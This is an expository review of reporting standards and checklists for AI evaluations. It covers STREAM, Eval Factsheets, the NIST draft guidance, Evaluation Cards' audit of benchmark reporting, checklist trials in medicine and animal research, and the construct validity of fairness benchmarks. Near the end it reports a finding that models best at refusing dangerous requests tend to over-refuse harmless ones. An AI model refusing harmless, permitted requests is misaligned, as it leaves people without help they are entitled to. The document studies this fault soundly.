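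The card lists the input and output types and the languages that the developer tested, which may be fewer than the languages in the training data. It reports each result with its benchmark, metric and prompting method, including whether the prompt included worked examples. Safety tests have their own section, and so do outside risk assessments, which are listed with the assessor's name and a link.

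When Dhar and colleagues filled in a card for OLMo 2, an openly published language model, the only safety result they found was an average across six datasets. Readers could not tell from that average how the model did on bias and toxic language separately.

Dhar and colleagues also want each report to come with a way to challenge it: a form, a named team, and published deadlines for a response. STREAM has no such item. A rejected job applicant might find a way to challenge the report more useful than any of the statistics.

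In *Eval Factsheets* (2025), Bordes, Ross and colleagues present a questionnaire for documenting the benchmark itself. Its 27 questions fall under five headings: who made the test and why, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and what evidence suggests that it is reliable and valid. They filled in a factsheet for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It records that an estimated 5% of the labels are wrong and that the photographs are biased towards Western settings. It also warns against using the collection to assess fairness, which a company quoting an ImageNet score has little reason to mention.

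One factsheet can serve every report that uses the same benchmark, which Bordes and colleagues see as a way to avoid duplication. McCaslin and colleagues take the opposite approach in STREAM, where information counts only if it is in the company's own report, even when the benchmark's creators have published it elsewhere. Linking to a factsheet saves the writer work and keeps the details consistent. But Dhar and colleagues had to search cited papers and benchmark websites to learn which metric OLMo 2's developers had used, and most buyers would give up sooner. A sensible compromise is to put whatever could change a reader's interpretation of the score in the report and link to the rest.

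NIST, the US federal standards institute, is also working on guidance. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation prepared a draft, *NIST AI 800-2 Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which NIST announced on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff.

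Comments on the NIST draft closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights organisations praised the effort and asked NIST to strengthen and expand it. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, already refers readers to the draft for advice on testing AI agents.

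### Checklists for a system in use

A benchmark report can be complete without mentioning a single person whom the system affects. Two broader instruments try to fill this gap.

The Coalition for Health AI's checklist follows a medical AI system from planning to routine use. The June 2024 version has more than 140 questions for the stage just before a pilot. A "reporter" collects evidence from specialists and writes a short answer to each question. A "reviewer", who may be an executive in the same organisation or an independent outsider, then records separately whether the reporter supplied the evidence and whether the system meets the criterion.

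The coalition illustrates this with a tool that predicts asthma attacks in children. The reporter writes that emergency admissions fell overall but that Black patients had more admissions after discharge than the majority group at the same risk threshold. The reviewer marks the evidence as "partial" because the reporter did not explain the choice of threshold, and notes the worse outcome for Black patients. The criterion is also marked "partial". But its wording concerns whether the team will systematically compare outcomes between groups, so a team could make the comparison, find a large gap, and still earn a full "yes".

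The checklist can't be scored by counting "yes" answers, because a "yes" is not always favorable. One question is whether the system uses protected characteristics, such as race, or proxies for them, and a "yes" calls for further questions about clinical need. The coalition says that the checklist is not a pass-or-fail test.

*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) focuses on a system's intended use. Its template starts with the purpose of that use, the technical capability behind it, the field, who runs the system, and the people it affects. Sections on risks, mitigation, benefits and governance follow. 32 prompts help developers gather the information.

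The team wrote a first version with two compliance experts, drawing on the EU's AI Act, NIST's risk framework and the management standard ISO 42001. They then revised it in sessions with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. The practitioners had trouble thinking of realistic risks when the template sorted them by who might suffer, such as individuals, groups or society. The fifth and final version sorts risks by whether they arise in the technology, in people's interaction with it, or in its wider effects.

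In the evaluation, 8 practitioners and 5 compliance experts read a completed report on a meeting app and a baseline report with a more traditional structure. They rated the new report as more complete and broader in scope, and found both easy to use. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because all the practitioners worked for the company that had developed the app, and the study measured readers' impressions, not whether the report helped anyone catch a problem. The baseline also left out the benefits, so it was bound to look less complete.

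### A bias score, reported in full

Suppose the CV product's vendor advertises that "the model scored 92% on a bias test". The table shows what a full report might add. All the details are invented.

| Item | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Property and definition | Equal treatment of applicants who differ only in name. A pair of applications passes if the model treats both alike |
| Groups covered | 600 pairs with a man's and a woman's name: 96% pass. 400 pairs with names common among white and Black Americans: 86% pass |
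| Model version | Version 2.1, with the same safeguards as the product on sale |
| Prompts and settings | One instruction, printed in full, with the setting for randomness at zero. Four other wordings gave 88% to 93% |
| Scoring | Software compares the two answers, "invite" or "reject". In 30 pairs the model declined to answer for both applicants, and the software counted a pass |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals: 92% ± 1.7 points overall, 96% ± 1.6 for gender, 86% ± 3.4 for ethnicity |
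| Comparison point | Given the same application twice, the model answered alike 99% of the time. It invited 30% of applicants. The vendor had set a pass mark of 90% in advance |
| Limits | American names and short applications in English. Nothing on age or disability. The test is public, so the model may have seen it in training |
| Who ran it | The vendor's own staff, using a test from a university |

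The overall pass rate depends partly on how many pairs of each kind the test contains. The model passed 576 of the 600 gender pairs (96%) and 344 of the 400 ethnicity pairs (86%), for a total of 920 out of 1,000, or 92%. At the same rates, a test with 400 gender pairs and 600 ethnicity pairs would have produced 384 + 516 = 900 passes, or 90%.

As defined, the score measures the model's consistency but doesn't show which applicant it rejected when it was inconsistent. A good report would include those counts. Suppose that in the 56 ethnicity pairs that failed, the model rejected the applicant with the name common among Black Americans 45 times and the other applicant 11 times. If the names made no systematic difference, the split should be near 28 to 28, so a split this uneven suggests discrimination rather than erratic decisions.

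The scoring rule matters because of the 30 pairs without an answer. Excluding them gives 890 passes out of 970, or 91.8%, which hardly changes the result. Counting them as failures gives 89%, which is below the vendor's pass mark.

The usual formula for the uncertainty takes the square root of 0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000, about 0.0086, and multiplies it by 1.96 to get 1.7 percentage points. This accounts for chance in which pairs ended up in the test but not for the choice of prompt, and one of the other wordings lowered the score by four points. The formula also treats the pairs as unrelated, so the true uncertainty is probably larger when test writers make dozens of pairs from one template, as they often do. A companion document from NIST, AI 800-3, tests a more flexible family of statistical models on results from 22 language models and finds that this family often measures uncertainty more precisely.

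The comparison point is needed because a model that rejects everybody would score 100%, since it treats both members of every pair alike. This model invites 30% of applicants, so it does distinguish between them. The repeated applications show that random variation might explain about one of the eight points missing from a perfect score, but not the rest.

The remaining items help buyers judge whether the result applies to them. If the vendor now sells version 2.2, or the buyer recruits in Germany, the test is weak evidence of how the product would perform for that buyer. Because the vendor's staff ran the test, a buyer may also want to know who could have stopped them from trying several prompts and publishing only the best result. The Audit Cards proposal would have evaluators disclose more about the conditions they work under.

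The vendor could report the most important facts in two sentences, hardly longer than the average product description: "In our own test of version 2.1, changing a man's name to a woman's left the decision unchanged in 96% of pairs, but changing between names common among white and Black Americans left it unchanged in only 86%. Most of the changed decisions in the second group went against the applicant with the name common among Black Americans."

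### Short lists and long ones

Checklist developers disagree about how much to make compulsory. Companies often write their reports under pressure to release a product, and a long form makes careless answers more likely. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. The Coalition for Health AI, whose list is much longer, does not expect every organisation to manage all of it yet.

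Making items optional reduces the work for authors. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate proposal from the similarly named EvalCards, accepts partly completed cards because they still produce a structured record. But authors can skip whatever embarrasses them, which also makes reports harder to compare, as with ALTAI's optional questions.

Unexplained blanks are another problem. In the example cards by Dhar and colleagues, "N.A" means that the information was not publicly available, so the reader cannot tell whether the developer never ran a safety test or ran one and kept the result private. A one-line explanation would be much more informative, and STREAM encourages one in some cases. If the evaluators tested no alternative conditions, the report has to say so, but it can still earn full credit by explaining why. The coalition's form also has a column for items that do not apply or that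 the reporter cannot complete, with room for a reason.

Bordes and colleagues prioritize what others need to repeat a test and leave fuller coverage optional. This order is questionable for ethics assessments, because another laboratory might reproduce the 92% result without learning that the test ignores disabled applicants.

A checklist probably works best with a short compulsory core and extra items that apply only under certain conditions. STREAM, for example, includes questions about graders only if people did the grading. An item belongs in the core if leaving it out could reverse a reader's conclusion. In the bias example, that clearly includes the results by group and the treatment of unanswered pairs, but not the brand of computer that ran the test.

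### What a report may leave out

STREAM lets companies omit details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard if they show those details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Companies may black out passages in sample questions, as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is. They may also omit details that would identify individual graders.

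Few fairness tests contain anything so dangerous, but there are other reasons for secrecy. Real job applications contain personal data. If only three applicants in a sample used a wheelchair, publishing their results separately might identify them, so the assessors could merge small groups and state that they had done so. Developers can also train a model on published test questions, deliberately or not, which makes its score much less meaningful. Bordes and colleagues recognise that hidden questions make a result harder to reproduce, and suggest documenting how large the hidden part of the test is, whether it resembles the public part, who has access and how often the test's owners replace it.

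Commercial secrecy is harder to judge. McCaslin and colleagues did not want to force companies to reveal proprietary methods, and a vendor may reasonably refuse to publish its source code. Protecting proprietary methods does not justify hiding the number of test items, the groups covered, the model version or an unfavourable result, because competitors could not copy the product from these facts. Publishing them might cost the vendor sales, but buyers need them to decide whether to buy the product.

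## How complete published reports are and whether checklists change practice

Most published results of AI tests lack the details listed in reporting checklists. Researchers usually check for these details by searching documents by hand, as Dhar and colleagues did for three models. *Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, introduced software that checks thousands of models.

### How *Evaluation Cards* measures reporting

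The team found 748 papers in a literature search and kept 52, published between 2020 and 2025, that proposed practices or reporting standards for AI evaluation. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations and classified them independently, with high agreement.

The resulting framework has five parts. "Design" covers the goals of the test, the property it measures and the ethics of involving human subjects. "Before execution" covers scoring rules, pilot runs and whether the model might have seen the questions. "Execution" covers the logs and any changes made during the run. "Lifecycle" covers access to the data and later maintenance, and "reporting and publication" covers what others need to repeat the work.

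The team also interviewed people who run evaluations or use them in policy work. The abstract gives 10 interviews and 101,843 results, while the main text gives 12 and 101,955. The two counts of results differ by about 0.1%, too little to affect the findings.

Software can check only what somebody has published, and decisions such as whether to do a pilot run often leave no public trace. The team therefore reduced the framework to 28 fields. The software fills most of them from a shared database of test results and a collection of benchmark descriptions, which a language model wrote from papers and online repositories. It then computes four signals:

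| Signal | Question | How the software computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else run the test again? | It flags a result if the temperature (how random the model's answers are) or the maximum length of the output is missing. Tests of AI agents also need the testing software, the plan and the limits on the agent |
| Completeness | How well documented is the benchmark? | It averages the 28 fields, counting 1 for a full field, 0 for an empty one and a fraction for a partly filled one |
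| Provenance | Who reported the score? | It labels the reporter as the developer, an outsider or both together, notes whether anyone else reported the score, and lists known risks of the benchmark |
| Comparability | Do different reports of a score agree? | It subtracts the lowest score from the highest, divides by the length of the scale, and flags anything above 0.05 |

For example, three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. The software flags this difference of 14.2 percentage points, or 0.142 on a 0-to-1 scale. It runs the same check on scores that one organisation obtained with different settings.

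### What the software found

By 4 June 2026 the database covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with results from 30 organisations. Of its 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one field needed to repeat the test. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. All the results for agents lacked the plan and the limits.

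In 180 cases, developers and outsiders had both published results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness. Readers could rarely check one organisation's score against another's, because only one organisation had reported results for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. The software found 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had used the same metric, and in 94 of these groups (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale.

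### How far to trust the figures

A missing field does not make a score wrong, since a developer may have run the test correctly but not published the temperature. The figures also depend heavily on what the database contains.

The median completeness score was only 10.7%, or 3 of 28 fields, mainly because just 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a description in the collection. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the others 11%. A benchmark with an excellent paper of its own could score just as low if the collection had no description of it. The median is therefore a poor measure of how carefully benchmark creators document their work.

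The 96.5% figure also calls for caution. Some of the results come from public leaderboards, so a setting that the developer stated in a paper may be missing from the database. The two settings are irrelevant to some tests, such as a bias test that compares the likelihood of two sentences and does not require the model to write anything. However, a result can pass the check even if the prompt's wording is not reported, and changes in wording moved the score by up to four points in the CV example.

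*Evaluation Cards* also reports a much lower disagreement rate, with scores diverging in only 7.2% of pairings that had more than one reporter, or about 65 out of 900. Most of the 900 pairings apparently had no shared metric that the software could compare, and the lower figure counts them as if they agreed. The 51.9% figure excludes them, but it is based on only 181 groups, and the models and benchmarks that several organisations choose to test are unlikely to be typical.

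The 5% threshold does not account for sampling variation. On a test with 30 questions, two different answers change the score by 6.7 points, which could easily happen between two runs of the same model. A four-point gap on a test with 10,000 questions would almost certainly be real, but the software would not flag it.

Some disagreements between scores may come from matching errors. The software has to match different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". In a sample the team checked, 98.3% of model matches were correct, but only 77.4% of benchmark matches were. In one flagged case, two organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on the same benchmark. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different ones.

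The database covers benchmarks for language models in general, and none of its 18 categories is fairness or ethics. The nearest is safety, where only 0.8% of results came from developers alone, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents. That low share is encouraging, but it does not show how complete the reports on safety tests are. The study does not cover audits or impact assessments.

### Whether checklists make reports more complete

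The best before-and-after evidence from AI research comes from natural language processing (NLP) conferences, which in 2020 began requiring authors to complete a reproducibility checklist with each submission. Authors had to say whether their paper contained each item, but they could answer "no" and still submit.

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared accepted papers with a sample of 50 from 2018, before the checklist. Eight of the ten items they could compare had become more common. However, the later figures are self-reported, whereas researchers checked the 2018 papers by hand. Reporting rates also hardly changed between the four conferences, so any improvement seems to have come at the start.

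Authors' checklist answers can be very inaccurate. At NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, authors said they had provided code for 38.8% of submissions in 2019, but reviewers put the figure at 27.7%. In the NLP data, papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with a "yes" for every item were accepted less often than this trend predicts. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors answered "yes" to everything just to get through the form.

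The conferences sometimes accepted papers that presented new data without sharing it or describing how the researchers had collected it. They accepted 28.9% of these papers, compared with 39.4% of all papers.

In medicine, *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) checked 65 trials against CONSORT-AI, the checklist for clinical trials of AI. The median trial met 90% of the items, counting those that did not apply as met. The median was 96% among the ten trials that reported using CONSORT-AI and 84% among the 41 that mentioned no guideline.

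The checklist may not have caused this difference, since researchers who choose to use one are probably more careful anyway. Martindale and colleagues, some of whom had helped to develop CONSORT-AI, had no earlier trials for comparison and found no significant change over time. Of the 52 journals that had published the trials, only two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it.

Despite the high median, only 20% of the trials stated which version of the algorithm they had tested. A hospital could therefore read a report that is 90% complete and still not know whether the result applies to the product on sale.

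Reviews of medical imaging research report lower figures. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* (2026) found that 34 studies met, on average, 71% of CLAIM, an imaging checklist, but only seven explained how they handled missing data. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (2025) scored 325 studies on the same checklist. Their methods sections averaged 19.8 of 38 points, although overall scores rose over the years.

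Such figures are weak evidence of a checklist's effect, because authors report many of the items anyway. *Artificial intelligence for MRI stroke detection* (2024) covered studies whose authors never said they had followed the MI-CLAIM checklist, but who together reported 72% of its items. Scores could also rise because reporting habits improved across the whole field.

### A controlled trial from animal research

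A randomised trial can separate the effect of a checklist from the carefulness of the people who choose to use it. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (2019) describes one concerning ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for experiments on live animals.

Researchers randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE into two groups. The journal asked authors in one group to complete the ARRIVE checklist and handled the other group as usual. Trained reviewers, working in pairs, checked the manuscripts against a 108-item version of the guideline. No paper in either group complied fully. Reporting improved on only one part of the guideline, how the animals were kept, which 74.1% of papers in the checklist group reported, compared with 52.1% in the other group.

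Full compliance with 108 items is a very high bar, but that does not easily explain why almost none of the separate parts improved. The most likely reason is that the journal only requested the checklist. Endorsement seems to have even less effect. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* (2018) found that journals that supported the guideline were no better at fully reporting its items in 2015 than journals that did not.

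Authors may also claim to have followed a guideline when they have not. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (2023) examined 250 studies from 2018. In 18 of them, the researchers claimed to comply with ARRIVE, but none of the 18 came close to complying. Three had published a completed checklist, but the checklists did not always match the papers. Important information, such as the animals' state of health, was missing or marked "not relevant".

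The same paper mentions a more hopeful result: reporting in ten Nature journals improved relative to similar journals after a checklist became compulsory. Journals can differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it fits the idea that a checklist works when an editor can delay a paper for not following it. AI companies that follow a voluntary standard such as STREAM have no such editor, so the PLOS ONE result may better predict what they will do.

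### The charge of box-ticking

Even if checklists improve reports, they may not improve the work behind them. People in the industry were already worried about this in 2020, when Madaio, Stark and colleagues developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*). The team held 14 interviews and then 27 workshops, where participants commented on drafts and sketched how their companies might use the checklist.

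Many participants said that fairness work depended on a few committed individuals who happened to notice a problem. Speaking up could delay a product and damage a career, and one participant described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". Participants hoped that a checklist would create an official time for raising concerns, so that people could do so without being troublemakers.

They also feared that colleagues would fill it in superficially and believe they had dealt with fairness. One expected "really procedural understandings of fairness". Another warned that teams would game any item with a numerical target. Madaio and colleagues therefore left out thresholds and asked teams to define their own fairness criteria. This makes the checklist harder to game, but it also makes completed checklists harder to compare.

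Checklists have had mixed results in other industries. Airline pilots skipped items they thought other checks had covered, which contributed to several crashes in the 1980s. In surgery, checklists made nurses more willing to raise safety concerns. The 2020 study could not show which pattern fairness checklists would follow, because it recorded practitioners' expectations and did not test the checklist in use.

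*The rise of checkbox AI ethics* (Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena, 2024) summarised 17 earlier reviews of practical tools for AI ethics, about half of them about health. One of these reviews found that fewer than a third of the tools directly addressed how to judge whether they had worked. Another found that most tool developers did not say whether they had followed a formal method, and that none explained how they had ensured validity and reliability.

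The review by Kijewski and colleagues found that hardly anyone has checked whether people tick boxes thoughtlessly, although its title suggests that they do. It also reports that few organisations use the tools, often because they take too much time and skill or come without instructions, so lack of use may be a bigger problem than misuse.

A more serious criticism is that completing a checklist can do harm. A team with limited time may fill in the form instead of running another test, and readers may then take the completed form as a sign of a good assessment. *Evaluation Cards* calls this risk "safetywashing". It omits letter grades and pass marks partly to discourage this, but acknowledges that doing so will not fully prevent the misreading.

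### The reply that checklists expose omissions

Readers seldom notice what a report leaves out. Someone who reads that a hiring model scored 92% on a bias test may never wonder about applicants with disabilities. If a checklist has a line for disability, the vendor has to give a result, leave the line blank or make a false statement. Readers can ask about a blank, and a false statement is specific enough for someone to disprove, as the NeurIPS reviewers did with the claims about code.

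This defence works even if nobody fills in the form thoughtfully, but only if readers can see the answers. The NLP conferences in the study did not make them public. Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing them, and one of the main conferences planned to do so from 2023. The defence also depends on someone having the time and access to check the answers, which a rejected job applicant lacks.

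In *Adressing the Value of Checklists in AI Ethics Training*, Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025) defend checklists on different grounds. Replying to critics of their own checklist, they argue that it structures ethical reflection without replacing it, because users have to select the concerns that matter most in their case. This is a good way to teach, but as a means of disclosure it has the same weakness as any list of optional items, which is that users can leave items out.

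Much of the dispute arises because critics are mostly talking about developers, who may not do better work because of a form, while defenders who stress omissions are talking about readers, who may still learn something from it. Both could be right, and the evidence so far rules out neither claim. It does suggest that asking authors to fill in a checklist is not enough to produce complete reports.

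### Evidence that would decide the question

Comparing how completely studies are reported with how well they were done cannot show whether checklists improve the way studies are conducted. In the review of stroke detection, studies with a low risk of bias reported 84% of the checklist items, while the others reported 63%. But reviewers judge the risk of bias largely from the published paper, so they can mistake a sound study with an incomplete report for a poor one.

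In a better test, researchers would give development teams a system with a hidden fault, such as a CV ranker that marks applicants down for career breaks. They would randomly assign each team a checklist, an equally long open discussion or no extra task. The discussion group would provide the comparison that Johnson and Heidari's classroom study lacked.

If the checklist teams found the fault more often than the discussion teams, the checklist would have improved the assessment itself. If they only wrote fuller reports, the critics would be right that checklists don't improve how assessments are conducted. Researchers should also check the teams' answers against their test logs, since a fuller report may contain more false claims.

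If 30% of teams found the fault after a discussion and 50% found it with a checklist, such a trial would need about 90 teams in each of those groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with many products could instead introduce the checklist to its teams in random order and have independent testers look for faults before each release.

Testing the claim about readers requires a separate and much cheaper experiment. Researchers could write reports on sound and flawed assessments, add a completed checklist to half of each group, and ask buyers how much they trust the results. If the checklist lowers trust only in the flawed assessments, it helps readers spot flaws. If it raises trust in both, the fear of safetywashing is justified.

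Conferences and regulators could also test the effect of enforcement. They could request the checklist from all submitters but return incomplete submissions only to a randomly chosen half. The main extra cost would be paying people to read the reports and check the answers.

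## Whether a score measures the ethical property it names

A repeatable, fully reported test can still measure the wrong thing. The CV product's vendor could publish every detail behind its 92%, and a buyer could still doubt that giving two names the same answer amounts to fairness. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the property it names. *BiAxisBias* (2026) notes that it concerns how a score is interpreted, not only whether the score is repeatable.

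*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a harmful mismatch in US healthcare between a score and the need it was supposed to measure. Software was meant to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, but it predicted who would cost the most, treating cost as a sign of need. People with poor access to doctors cost less than equally ill people with good access, so even perfect predictions of cost would not have solved the problem. In one such system, Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health, and only 18% of the patients it selected were Black.

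### From a contested concept to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate generative AI face the same difficulty as social scientists who measure democracy or ideology, because nobody can observe the property directly and people disagree about what it means. They adapt a four-level scheme from political science. The table applies the scheme to their example, text that demeans social groups, and to the CV product. The numbers and the CV entries are invented.

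| Level | Demeaning text | Fairness of the CV product |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the word | All social groups and every way of demeaning them | Equal treatment, equal results, making up for past exclusion, and more |
| Systematised concept: an explicit definition tied to things people can observe | Phrases that liken women, people over 40 or disabled people to animals, objects or diseases | Equally qualified men and women have the same chance of an interview |
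| Instruments: the procedures that produce the numbers | Guidelines for annotators and a rule for adding up their counts | Matched applications, a rule for judging qualifications and a formula for the gap |
| Measurements: the numbers themselves | 14 such phrases in 1,000 outputs | A gap of three percentage points |

The VCIO model also leads from a value to something an assessor can look up. Wallach and colleagues add a step called interrogation, in which the team checks the instruments and numbers against other evidence before anyone relies on them. They also separate arguments about the definition from arguments about the procedure, so that people without technical training can help decide the definition. For example, a job applicant can say whether a career break should count against someone, even though few applicants could find that choice in a scoring script.

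Machine learning researchers often build a test for a broad concept without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, offer only general definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. If they decided differently from one another, it is unclear exactly what the scores measure.

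### Where two careful teams can part

Two teams measuring how fairly the CV product treats men and women can use the same data, make no mistakes and still reach opposite verdicts.

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, show where the choices lie. They want anyone defining unfairness to state which harm or benefit is at stake, which factors justify different treatment, and which factors are morally arbitrary. They build on a principle from political philosophy, fair equality of chances, which they write as

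F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d).

Here F is the distribution of the benefit or harm b, d stands for the factors that justify different treatment, and s and s′ are groups that differ in a morally arbitrary trait. For the CV product, the equation requires that equally qualified men and women have the same chance of an interview.

The equation does not specify what belongs in d. Suppose the product selects 40% of applicants with an unbroken work record and 20% of those with a career break, whatever their sex. Half of the women and a tenth of the men have had a break, and the applicants are otherwise equally qualified. The first team counts an unbroken record as a qualification, so it compares men and women with the same kind of record. It finds that they are selected at equal rates and calls the product fair. The second team considers career breaks irrelevant to the job. It finds that the product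 selects 38% of the men and 30% of the women, and calls it unfair. More data would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what employers may reasonably hold against an applicant.

A famous dispute over COMPAS, software that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending, had the same structure. An investigation led by the journalist Julia Angwin found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than Black ones. The company behind it, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. An invented example shows how both statements can be true:

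| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| People with a high-risk rating | 500 | 200 |
| Of those, people who reoffend | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| People who do not reoffend but have a high-risk rating | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A high-risk rating is right 80% of the time in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group 1 are four times as likely to get the rating. The software could match these error rates by wrongly rating 160 people in group 2 as high risk instead of 40. A high-risk rating would then be right only 50% of the time in group 2, but still 80% of the time in group 1.

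Several researchers proved that a system like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides were arguing about values, and that the mathematics made this hard to see for the people with most at stake. They also point out that COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. Neither standard corrects this weakness. If the police arrest one group more readily, that will affect the scores.

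Teams that agree on a definition can still measure the property differently. To count demeaning phrases, one team might hire sociolinguists, who know the linguistic patterns, and another might ask members of the groups concerned, who know how such phrases are used against them. Crowdworkers would be cheaper but would need more training. The teams also have to choose a sample, and a result for applications to office jobs may not hold for applications to warehouse jobs.

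Truong and colleagues compare three published measures of stereotyping to show how much such choices can matter. Marked Persons counts the words that set one group apart from a supposedly normal one. Counterfactual Sentiment Bias measures how much the tone of a text changes when only the group in the prompt changes. Psycholinguistic Norms scores a text using a list of words that psychologists have rated for emotion. A text that calls a woman "exotic" might do badly on the first measure and well on the second, because the word sounds like praise. The measures produce a frequency, a distance between two distributions and a weighted average, respectively, with no obvious way to convert one into another, and none comes with a threshold for an acceptable result.

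### What benchmark developers offer as evidence

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how carefully researchers develop benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. Human reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

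A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each paper, covering the property, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. Some of the results were:

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the property it measured | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar properties | 35.2% |
| Compared models using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

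Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the property has many possible definitions or no clear one. A fairness benchmark should not be faulted for this, because every definition of fairness is contested. Giving no definition is worse, because readers cannot tell whether they disagree with the one being used.

The figure for evidence of validity is probably too high, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Most papers in the review had only one main reviewer, and agreement was moderate when two people reviewed the same paper. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks were about alignment, the category that includes properties such as harmlessness. The sample also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, which buyers may be more likely to come across.

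Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for benchmark developers. Developers should define the property, including what the definition leaves out, and measure only that property. They should choose test items that represent the whole range of the task, explain the weaknesses of any data they reuse, and check whether models have already seen the questions in training. They should also compare models with statistical methods, study the errors, and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

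Studying errors can reveal that a model gets the right answers for the wrong reason. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) describe a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%.

A benchmark can also be valid for a narrow claim but not for a broad one. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are more doubtful that its scores are evidence of logical reasoning. Similarly, the CV vendor's test is decent evidence about how the product responds to a change of name, but much weaker evidence that the product is fair.

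### Comparing a test with other tests

Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence for validity. The simplest is face validity, meaning the test looks reasonable to people who examine it. Content validity requires the test to cover the important parts of the concept. Disabled people might notice, for example, that a list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational". Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the scores. If a company blocks every output that its test marks as demeaning, it may also block help for people who want to write about their own experience of abuse.

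Two of the seven types of validity depend on comparisons between tests. Convergent validity is how closely a test's results match those of other tests of the same or a similar property. Discriminant validity is how much its results differ from those of tests of other properties. A measure of demeaning text should agree with another measure of the same patterns. If it also agrees almost perfectly with a measure of hostile text, it may be detecting only hostility.

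Since 1959, psychologists have combined these comparisons by measuring several properties with several methods. This helps reveal when two tests agree because they use the same method. For example, two questionnaires about unrelated traits may give similar results because some people tick "agree" for every item.

Researchers normally compare a new test with one they have already validated. Few AI benchmarks, if any, have been validated, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared a large number of benchmarks with each other in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*.

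### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

The September 2026 study by Desai and colleagues covered 17 benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety, in which they included bias, ethics and privacy. They gave benchmarks with similar aims a shared label and ran them all on 53 models. They excluded eight benchmarks, which left 48. Four were too easy to separate the best models from the middling ones, and scores on the other four depended too much on whether a model kept to the answer format.

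The team calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Capability benchmarks with the same label usually agreed. Benchmarks for bias, for refusal (declining harmful requests) and for safety detection (recognising harmful content) often agreed weakly, and many correlations were near or below zero. A model that does well on one bias test may therefore do poorly on another.

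Some safety tests did measure something distinct. Over-refusal tests check whether a model turns down harmless requests, and their rankings correlated negatively with those of refusal tests (−0.42 on average). The models that were best at refusing dangerous requests tended to refuse too many harmless ones. This suggests that over-refusal tests catch a fault that refusal tests miss, as researchers intended.

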